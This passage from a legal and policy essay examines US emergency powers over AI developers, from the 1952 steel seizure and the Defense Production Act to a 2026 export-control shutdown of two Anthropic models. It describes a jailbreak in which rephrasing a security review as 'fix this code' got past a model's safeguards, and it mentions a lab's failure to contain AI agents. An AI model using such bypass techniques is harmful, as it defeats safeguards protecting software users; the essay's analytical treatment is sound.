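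### The steel seizure of 1952

Congress had authorized all of these measures. In 1952 President Harry Truman tried to take over an industry without its approval.

While American troops were fighting in Korea, the steel companies and the steelworkers' union could not agree on a new contract. Truman sent the dispute to a federal wage board, whose recommendations did not settle it, and the union called a national strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was due to begin, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Little changed inside the mills, because Sawyer told the company presidents to keep managing them, now on behalf of the United States. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

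Truman had other options. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let him order the workers back for 80 days, but Congress had passed it over his veto and many people saw it as hostile to labor. The Defense Production Act, then two years old, contained a procedure for taking property, but his lawyers dismissed it as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

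The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on April 30, and an appeals court suspended his ruling the same day. The Supreme Court heard the case on May 12 and 13. On June 2, 55 days after the seizure, it ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

Justice Hugo Black wrote the Supreme Court's main opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). He reasoned that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. When Congress wrote the Taft-Hartley Act, it had considered letting presidents seize plants in emergencies and voted the idea down. Black also rejected the argument that a commander in chief may take over factories at home to supply an army abroad. The three dissenters, led by Chief Justice Fred Vinson, believed that the military and economic emergency justified Truman's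 seizure of the mills.

Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with Black and pointed out that Congress had authorized seizures at least 16 times since 1916. It had attached limits every time, such as a fixed period, a defined emergency or a duty to return a plant within 60 days of restoring production. He expressly left open whether a president could make a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. Such a seizure would be the obvious model for a president who had to act against an AI company before Congress could meet, though the Court has never ruled on whether one would be legal.

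After the decision, the steelworkers struck for 53 days. Some war production slowed, but the "national catastrophe" the government had predicted did not happen. The government had made that prediction in good faith, with far better information about steel than officials would probably have about an AI system.

### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers today rely less on Black's opinion than on Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown*. Justice Robert Jackson thought that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the subject, and he sorted cases into three groups:

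1. **Congress has authorized the act.** The president has all of his own power plus whatever Congress can delegate, and anyone who challenges him faces a heavy burden.
2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president has only his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. **Congress has opposed the act, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is "at its lowest ebb", because he has only his own powers minus any that Congress has over the matter.

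Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group. Congress had provided three ways to deal with such a problem, and Truman had used none of them.

As Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general in 1941, Jackson had defended the seizure of a California aircraft plant, which Truman's lawyers now cited as a precedent. Jackson replied that the cases were too different, and that a judge could not treat a lawyer's arguments for a client as law, even if the judge had made them himself. He suspected that the framers had left a general emergency power out of the Constitution because such powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He cited Weimar Germany as a warning and wartime Britain as a better example, because Parliament could take back the enormous powers that British ministers held. He concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls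 them.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Since 1950 the Defense Production Act has been the main American law for directing private industry. A president who relied on it to commandeer an AI company would be trying to fit Jackson's first category, in which the president acts with Congress's authorization, so the Act's exact wording matters.

Title I's powers of compulsion are in section 4511 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Priority in contracts and orders*. The president may require companies to accept national defense contracts they are capable of performing, and to put those contracts ahead of others. He may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential,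 and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption.

Congress added the word "services", which matters most for AI, to the allocation clause only in 1991, so the Korean War precedents concern metals and factories. Baker, a former chief judge of the country's highest military court, calls the clause's language close to "breathtaking" and found almost no use of it since that war. Later writers also count pandemic orders that redirected medical supplies to American use. Even counting those orders, courts have had little chance to decide how far the allocation power goes.

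The most useful of Title VII's supporting powers in an AI emergency would probably be the power to demand information, which lets the government require reports, inspect records and premises, and issue subpoenas. In 2023 President Joe Biden used it in an order that made developers report on how they trained their most powerful models, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Mehra argues that Biden had stretched a law about producing and supplying goods to cover speculative future harms. Her objection is weaker for an AI-driven attack on a power grid, because the act's definition of national defense includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. Baker suggested in 2021 that the government use the same power to watch for sudden advances in AI, and urged it to test the legal limits before a crisis.

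Another part of Title VII lets companies make joint plans under government supervision without breaking antitrust law. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to set up an agreement that helped companies coordinate the supply of protective equipment and other medical goods. Rival AI developers could use a similar agreement to share details of an attack or lend one another engineers.

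The Defense Production Act no longer lets the president seize a company. The original Title II let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed it to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Congress formally repealed it in 2009, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Defense Production Act of 1950*. An older provision that Jackson mentioned, in the draft law, still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory military order. That provision would be a poor fit for an AI developer, whose main asset is a file of model weights. A president who took over an AI developer without meeting the provision's conditions would argue that the case belonged in Jackson's second category because Congress had been silent about AI. The company would answer that it belonged in his third because Congress had written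 narrow seizure laws and repealed a broader one.

Presidents use the act for many purposes besides war, and most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, reported its use for energy in October. A House committee had voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would tighten Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The restriction appears narrower in the text of the House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). There, the emergency condition and a one-year limit, which the president could extend by 180 days, apply to controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. An order aimed at one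 AI company might not count as controlling general distribution, so the bill could leave the most contested use of the act almost unchanged.

### The February 2026 threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to give the military unrestricted use of Claude, the company's AI model. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* reports that he threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act or to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would require many military contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their military work. Anthropic was willing to loosen its terms, but not to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that fire without human involvement. Claude was then the only AI model in the military's most sensitive systems, and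 an official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic because "we need them and we need them now".

The dispute was over contract terms, not a sudden danger from AI, but the legal arguments would be much the same in an emergency. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that what the Act allows depends on exactly what the government demands, and he distinguishes three possibilities.

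**Priority access.** The government could move to the front of the queue for the same product that other customers buy. Rozenshtein considers this power well established, and Anthropic was not disputing it. It would be valuable in an AI-driven attack on infrastructure, because engineers at a power company could use a frontier model to find security flaws while ordinary customers waited.

**Removal of contract limits.** The Pentagon originally accepted a contract with Anthropic that prohibited certain uses of Claude. The government could argue that Claude without those limits is the same product on different terms, because the weights are the same, and that the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president chooses covers a change of terms. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to nobody without them. Federal rules usually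 let a company refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The lawyer Charlie Bullock thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favors the government.

**Forced retraining.** The government could also order Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused. This looks much more like demanding a new product. Baker found that the statute is ambiguous on whether companies must accept orders for things they do not ordinarily make. The disaster agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that they must, but the Commerce Department's rules by default let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied". Baker concluded that if Congress wanted so strong a power, it should say so clearly. Rozenshtein adds that the Supreme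 Court has become skeptical of vast powers drawn from ambiguous statutes and recently used that reasoning against Trump's emergency tariffs.

The government's best textual argument for retraining is that the Defense Production Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. The closest precedent is from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to grant the authority. The government could argue that its case is different because the FBI relied on a general law that helps courts carry out their orders, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly grants power to compel companies. Rozenshtein still expects that judges might hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product. Anthropic could also claim that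 choosing how a model behaves is a form of speech, a question courts have not settled.

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) also object, in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, that a model learns its safeguards in training and they affect how it reasons, so removing them produces a different system whose behavior is hard to predict. They probably overstate this, since Anthropic already made a version called Claude Gov with fewer restrictions for national security work. But Anthropic chose those changes and had time to test them. It would be riskier for the government to demand a retrained model within days, over the objections of the people who understood it best. Baker also notes that the act protects companies from contract claims when they obey an order, but probably not from claims that the product injured someone.

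The Pentagon's strongest argument was that in a democracy, elected officials and the courts, rather than a software supplier, should decide what the military may lawfully do. Lee and colleagues take this argument seriously, and it is a good reason not to give a company a permanent veto over defense policy. But it supports rules made by Congress, which Rozenshtein wants, much more than it supports a three-day ultimatum under a law written for steel and tanks. Hegseth could also buy from another company if he objected to Anthropic's terms.

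Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the act. Instead, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since using the act would have treated Claude as indispensable to the military, while the label treated it as a danger. Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which it said preserved both limits Anthropic had demanded. Anthropic sued on March 9.

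The threat was useful to the Pentagon even without an order. Baker observed in 2021 that the government can sometimes get a result through consultation just because it has a power it could use. This is often easier for everyone, as it was with vaccine suppliers in the pandemic. But if a company gives in to a threat, there may be no order for a judge to examine or for Congress to cancel. An emergency law for AI could require officials to put any demand backed by a threat of compulsion in writing and send a copy to a legislative committee.

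### What it would take to run an AI lab

If Congress authorized the government to take over a frontier AI developer, officials would need at least the model weights, enough computing power to run them, good security, and the cooperation of the staff.

The weights are the easiest asset to demand but also the easiest to get wrong, because officials would need every saved version, not only the one on sale. Even OpenAI overlooked one when it shut down its research models in July 2026. Officials would also need the software, data and records that make the weights usable. Many developers rent much of their computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, so officials may have to issue orders to those suppliers as well as to the developer.

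In most cases it would be safer to leave the weights where they are and send inspectors and security engineers to the company than to move the weights into government custody. Each additional copy gives thieves another target, and moving a model to an unfamiliar network during a crisis makes mistakes more likely. The August 2026 accident at the UK AI Security Institute showed that a government body with specialist staff can also fail to contain AI agents.

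Keeping staff would be the hardest problem. Title I excludes "contracts of employment", so it gives the president no power to keep an engineer at work. International human rights treaties may allow compulsory service in a life-threatening emergency, but American officials would need a separate law consistent with the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A government that removed a popular leader could face the same threat.

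Money would not easily solve this. Baker reported in 2021 that a new PhD in computer science could earn as much as $600,000 a year at a leading technology company, while the government's special hiring authority allowed a maximum of about $207,000. The government could avoid this limit by leaving everyone on the company's payroll, as Truman's order did with the steel mills. But some employees would object to the work itself, as Google's did when the company helped the Pentagon analyze drone footage.

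The wartime precedents make workers' cooperation look easier to get than it would be at an AI lab. In the steel seizure, the union called off its strike and its members worked for the government. Railway workers got higher wages under federal control, and the union at Montgomery Ward wanted the government to step in. Those seizures mainly went against the owners. Seizure worked badly when the workers objected. In 1943, coal miners went on strike even while the government controlled the mines. AI researchers might side with their company, and they could find other jobs far more easily than miners.

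### Where the factory comparison holds

The comparison with factories works best for computing power. Data centers are large, hard to move, and limited in capacity, so officials could give priority to hospitals or to engineers defending a power grid, much as they once allocated copper. Baker raises the possibility of giving government work priority on cloud computers in a crisis. Compensation would also be manageable, since cloud companies already charge by the hour.

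The comparison also fails because commandeering law developed mainly to keep production going. Truman wanted more steel, and the ventilator orders were meant to supply hospitals. In a loss of control, officials would want a company to stop running a model, and nothing in the Defense Production Act expressly lets them order that. They could try to allocate the computers to another use, but this would be an awkward way to switch off a model. A law that lets officials order a shutdown and demand the logs would suit the problem better and leave the company with its owners.

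After a theft of model weights, the government would mainly need the developer's knowledge of how the stolen model works. It is more likely to get that knowledge from willing employees than by taking over the company. In an attack on infrastructure, the government would need priority access to models and computers. Full government operation of a company makes sense mainly when the company refuses a valid order or its managers are part of the danger. Even then, the takeover should lapse within days unless Congress votes to continue it.

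Giving a company back would also be harder. When the railways returned to their owners in March 1920, the government no longer had any trains to run. An agency that returned an AI lab could keep a copy of the model weights, and the owners might never find out. The agency would still have the most valuable thing it had taken, perhaps without the company's safeguards. A takeover law would therefore have to limit how many copies officials may make, require a record of where each one goes, and let an independent inspector confirm that officials have deleted every copy.

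## Using existing law: the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models

The Defense Production Act does not expressly let officials make a company stop running a model. In June 2026, the US government's use of export control law nonetheless led to the shutdown of two Anthropic models. Congress wrote that law to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals. This is the closest any government has come to using an emergency power against a frontier model.

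### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and that nobody objected.

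Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day.

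Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the hours that followed. On the morning of Friday, June 12, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to the company's side, the government called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, the letter required Anthropic "until further notice" to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality,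 so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. According to a reporter's post collected by the website Backlist, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the ban on foreign use meant the model could not be out at all, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

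### How export control law reached a chatbot

The order depended on three pieces of law:

1. **The statute.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports that have both civilian and military uses. It covers software and technical information as well as physical goods.
2. **The "is informed" letter.** The department can skip the usual public rulemaking and privately inform one company that it needs a license from now on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Nobody had used one to cover every foreigner in the world.
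3. **The deemed-export rule.** Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a French student in Boston and to many of Anthropic's own engineers, though not to permanent residents.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the order fits poorly with the two provisions Lutnick cited. One concerns military-intelligence users from specific countries, including China and Russia, but he also applied it to Canadians and Japanese. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

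A larger doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Rozenshtein thinks the law fits model weights best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would reach only the foreign employees who work with them, not ordinary users, who receive only answers to their questions. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department said that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

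The government has two possible replies. The first, which Rozenshtein raises, is that a model's answers could be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not any kind of answer. The second is that a rival lab could distill a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this, so the worry is reasonable. But it would support limits on bulk use by suspected rivals much better than a ban on a German hospital's programmers.

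Lawyers disagree about how far the government overreached. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, while Charlie Bullock told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case for the government: when a jailbreak might give foreigners hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. That is a good argument for acting quickly, but it holds only if there was an export to stop. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had lost access, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, so no judge settled the question.

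### A grave flaw or a routine one

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public version of the government's case the day after the shutdown, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration acted "reluctantly". Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was clearly serious. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), senior officials gave Politico a similar account and described the controls as a last resort after hours of requests.

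Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that Friday, describes a "narrow" flaw. The company had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its mistakes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws in the code. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

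The security expert Katie Moussouris read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. According to CEPA, an American policy institute, the researchers had given the models code with known and deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review it for security problems but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". Moussouris pointed out that people who defend software need to do this every day.

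The evidence on the technical question favors Anthropic. The company had an interest in the answer, ran the tests itself and chose Moussouris. But other researchers with Amazon's report could repeat the tests, and the government published no technical finding to counter them.

The dispute over the refused request is harder to judge, and both sides may be largely right. Anthropic apparently did decline to withdraw Fable 5, because it thought the flaw was minor. It could still fairly complain that 90 minutes and a phone call gave it little chance to answer. A fix was possible, since Anthropic later trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. But the fix took days or weeks, and no developer knows how to prevent every jailbreak.

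Officials may also have been worried about who had access to Mythos. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to it, though Anthropic says nobody raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and cybersecurity agency, was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 Mythos users that the government had approved. If access was the main worry, including Mythos 5 in the order makes more sense. But a company cannot fix a problem it has not been told about, which is a practical reason to make officials state their grounds.

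### The shutdown as an emergency procedure

Officials went from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled or rented, and because the company obeyed.

Developers had no published standard for what would get a model shut down. An unnamed official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they fell short of Mythos, and that any model at its level would have to go through the administration. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards the government could have meant. It could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something new, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have the same one. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the second, stricter standard, because nobody can take an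 ability back once it has spread. That argument is strongest for weights that anyone can download. A developer can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although not what users have already learned from it. And if an attacker can switch to another model, a shutdown prevents little harm.

Anthropic got an informal hearing only after the shutdown, when its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. Hearing a company afterwards is reasonable if the order is short and someone other than the issuer reviews it. This order had no end date, and Lutnick, who had issued it, also decided when to lift it. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, objects in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that there was no stated threshold, no technical finding and no way to contest the order's scope, even though he believed the officials who thought the models'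 abilities were dangerous.

The administration deserves credit for giving up the controls after 18 days, but it kept a good deal of leverage. In his June 30 letter, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for its releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Although the law firm Spencer Fane had represented Legion, its *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) makes the fair point that the letter set no criteria for bringing back the requirement and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

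The order also applied to only one company, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply chain risk a few months earlier. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the shutdown. The best evidence that the order was not simply retaliation is that the government also intervened in an OpenAI release. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners the government had approved. Still, Anthropic was threatened with prosecution after it had released its models, whereas OpenAI received a request before its release. A published standard would have helped the administration show that it was not retaliating against Anthropic.

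Congress had passed the 2018 act but played no part in the decision. Six days after the shutdown, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asks for the evidence and the criteria for restoring access, and asks whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for new controls on emerging technology. The questions are sensible, but officials should have had to answer them in the order itself. Members of Congress later proposed their own shutdown bills.

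The shutdown also hurt people who defend computer systems. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse course, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, as Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports, although the agency may have kept earlier versions. Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout, which limited the damage. Krikorian's example of what defenders stood to lose was 271 Firefox bugs fixed in a single release, but that work used an earlier Mythos model.

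Allied governments had no warning of the shutdown and no say in it, and the first organizations to get Mythos 5 back were American. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. This could matter in a real emergency, because allies who expect Washington to cut them off will build or buy other models, and an American order cannot switch those off.

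### Economic and communications powers

A president could instead use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for the emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court rejected. Once the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the act lets him block or regulate many dealings in which foreigners have an interest. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the act may suit remote access to models better than export control law does. But Congress barred its use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the act as an even weaker basis for the June order.

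The president also has wartime powers over communications under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. If he proclaims a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, he can close radio stations or put them under government control. He can do the same to wire communications, which would include most of the internet's cables, only if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. These powers might let him cut a data center's connections during a foreign attack. They are poorly suited to an accident at an American lab, which would not involve a war or a threat of war.

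### Requests instead of orders

Officials often get what they want by asking. Weeks before the June order, Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos after the government asked it to, according to a source close to Anthropic. The largest known request concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transfers secret.

The New York Times reported on December 3, 2026, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had not broken the encryption in common use but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared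 that China might steal the work.

On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly stated that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat. They did not announce a pause, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every lab had agreed to one. But Reuters reported the same weekend that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, Google's had come to a near standstill in November, and OpenAI had paused too, according to the summary in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026). The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking research and give the agency the first look at important findings.

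In some ways the request was a better response than the June order. It covered several companies and a specific line of research, and it left their products running. Secrecy also had a justification, since announcing where encryption is weak would help attackers. VandeHei calls the episode "smart, proactive thinking".

But VandeHei also reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". After June, every lab knew what might follow a refusal, so it is hard to call these requests voluntary. Like the Pentagon's threat in February, the requests leave a company no order to challenge, and a researcher whose work stops may never learn why. Officials could report these requests to a legislative committee too, in private so that attackers don't learn the details. Each request should have an expiry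 date.

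## How courts review emergency measures

A lab that receives an order, not just a request, can challenge it in court. In most democracies, a court can cancel an order that exceeds an official's powers or violates someone's rights. In emergencies, though, judges often accept the executive's judgment instead of forming their own, which is called judicial deference. Some courts defer so far that they refuse to hear the case. More often, courts accept the government's account of the danger but still check whether the law allows the measure.

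### Why judges defer

The government usually holds the evidence and can keep much of it secret. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in the crash. The justices did not read the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and did not explain how the plane's secret equipment worked.

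Judges also know little about AI. A generalist judge has no good way to tell whether odd network traffic means that a model has escaped its operator's control. Normally each side's experts would explain the evidence and challenge the other side's account, but secrecy can exclude one side's experts.

Fear of error also inclines judges to uphold emergency measures. A judge who cancels a shutdown will be publicly blamed if the model goes on to disable a hospital. Upholding a needless shutdown costs the company money, but the public may never learn that it was needless.

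A court can avoid some of this risk by waiting until the danger has passed, but by then it can do little for the people who lived under the order. Sometimes the case becomes moot first. A customer sued over the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models, but the government lifted the controls a week later, before any judge had ruled.

Courts also need the executive to carry out their rulings, and a president may refuse. In 1942 the Supreme Court considered whether the army could try eight captured German saboteurs. Attorney General Francis Biddle later recalled that Roosevelt had told him he would not hand the men over, whatever a court ordered, and the warning apparently reached the justices. They upheld the military trial on July 31. The army executed six of the men on August 8, but the Court did not publish its reasons until the end of October.

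### Milligan and Korematsu

In October 1864, during the Civil War, soldiers arrested Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer who opposed the war. A military commission convicted him of conspiring against the government and sentenced him to hang, although Indiana's civilian courts were open. In April 1866 all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that the commission had no authority to try him. Five of them added that even Congress could not have given it that authority while the civilian courts were open. Milligan went free after 18 months in custody.

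During the Civil War, the Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports in the *Prize Cases*. It decided *Ex parte Milligan* a year after the war ended, and Justice David Davis admitted in the Court's opinion that the wartime mood had not allowed the calm such a question required.

In December 1944, with the Second World War still under way, the Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction by six votes to three. Korematsu, an American citizen born in Oakland, California, had stayed near his home in 1942 after the army ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave the area. Hugo Black, who wrote the majority opinion and later the main opinion against Truman's steel seizure, accepted the army's judgment that it could not quickly separate loyal people from disloyal ones. Robert Jackson dissented. He doubted that judges could assess such a military claim, but he thought that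 approving the order would leave a principle lying about "like a loaded weapon" for later officials to pick up.

The Court had relied on a misleading record. A report by General John DeWitt, who ordered the removals, alleged that people on the coast had been signaling to Japanese ships. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated such claims and found no evidence for them. Naval intelligence had concluded that officials could deal with the few dangerous people individually. Justice Department lawyers knew much of this and drafted a footnote to warn the Court, but their superiors replaced it with vaguer wording after the War Department objected.

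Researchers found the documents in the early 1980s, and in 1983 a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction. The Supreme Court called its decision against Korematsu "gravely wrong" in 2018, in a case where it deferred to President Trump on national security and upheld his ban on travel from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim.

The two cases also differ in scale, since Milligan was one man and the army removed more than 100,000 people. But the timing probably mattered most, along with the fact that the justices in 1944 had nobody independent to tell them the signaling story was false. A judge could be in the same position in an AI emergency, because the government and the developer would hold the logs.

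### Liversidge and Belmarsh

Britain went through a similar change over a longer period. A wartime regulation let the home secretary detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" had hostile associations. The government detained Robert Liversidge, a businessman, in 1940, and he asked for the reasons. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled four to one that the government did not have to give them. The majority read the regulation to mean that the home secretary only had to think he had reasonable cause.

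Lord Atkin, dissenting, complained of judges who were "more executive minded than the executive". He said the only authority he knew for the majority's reading was Humpty Dumpty, who made words mean whatever he chose. "Reasonable cause" was an ordinary phrase that British courts routinely applied to the police. Later judges came to agree with him, and in 1979 Lord Diplock called the majority "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong".

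After September 11, the British Parliament allowed the government to hold foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if it could not deport them. This required Britain to derogate from the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights. In December 2004 the House of Lords ruled eight to one for the detainees, most of whom were held in Belmarsh prison in London. Nearly all the judges accepted the government's view that an emergency existed, but the court found the policy disproportionate and discriminatory because it left British citizens who posed the same threat at liberty.

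The law had changed since 1941. The Human Rights Act of 1998 required British judges to ask whether a measure was necessary, and in 2004 the country faced a serious threat but not a possible invasion. The judges still could not strike down an act of Parliament. The men stayed in prison or under other restrictions until Parliament replaced the law in March 2005, by which time some had been in custody for more than three years.

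The Lords' question suits an AI case because judges need no secret evidence or technical training to see that a government is treating similar threats differently. A judge reviewing the June 2026 order could have asked why it covered Fable 5 when, according to Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws.

### Limits on worship during the pandemic

A much faster reversal came during the pandemic. In May 2020 the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to block California's cap on church attendance of a quarter of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials needed especially broad latitude when the science was uncertain. In November the Court blocked New York's attendance limits of 10 and 25 people in the worst-hit areas, also by five to four. The majority wrote that "even in a pandemic, the Constitution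 cannot be put away and forgotten".

Amy Coney Barrett, who had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg in October, cast the deciding vote in the New York case. The other eight justices sat in both cases and lined up the same way each time. New York's limits were stricter, and the justices' being less frightened and better informed may have played some part. But how much a court defers can still depend on who sits on it, which makes deference a poor basis for planning an emergency regime.

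### The Supreme Court in wartime, 1941 to 2001

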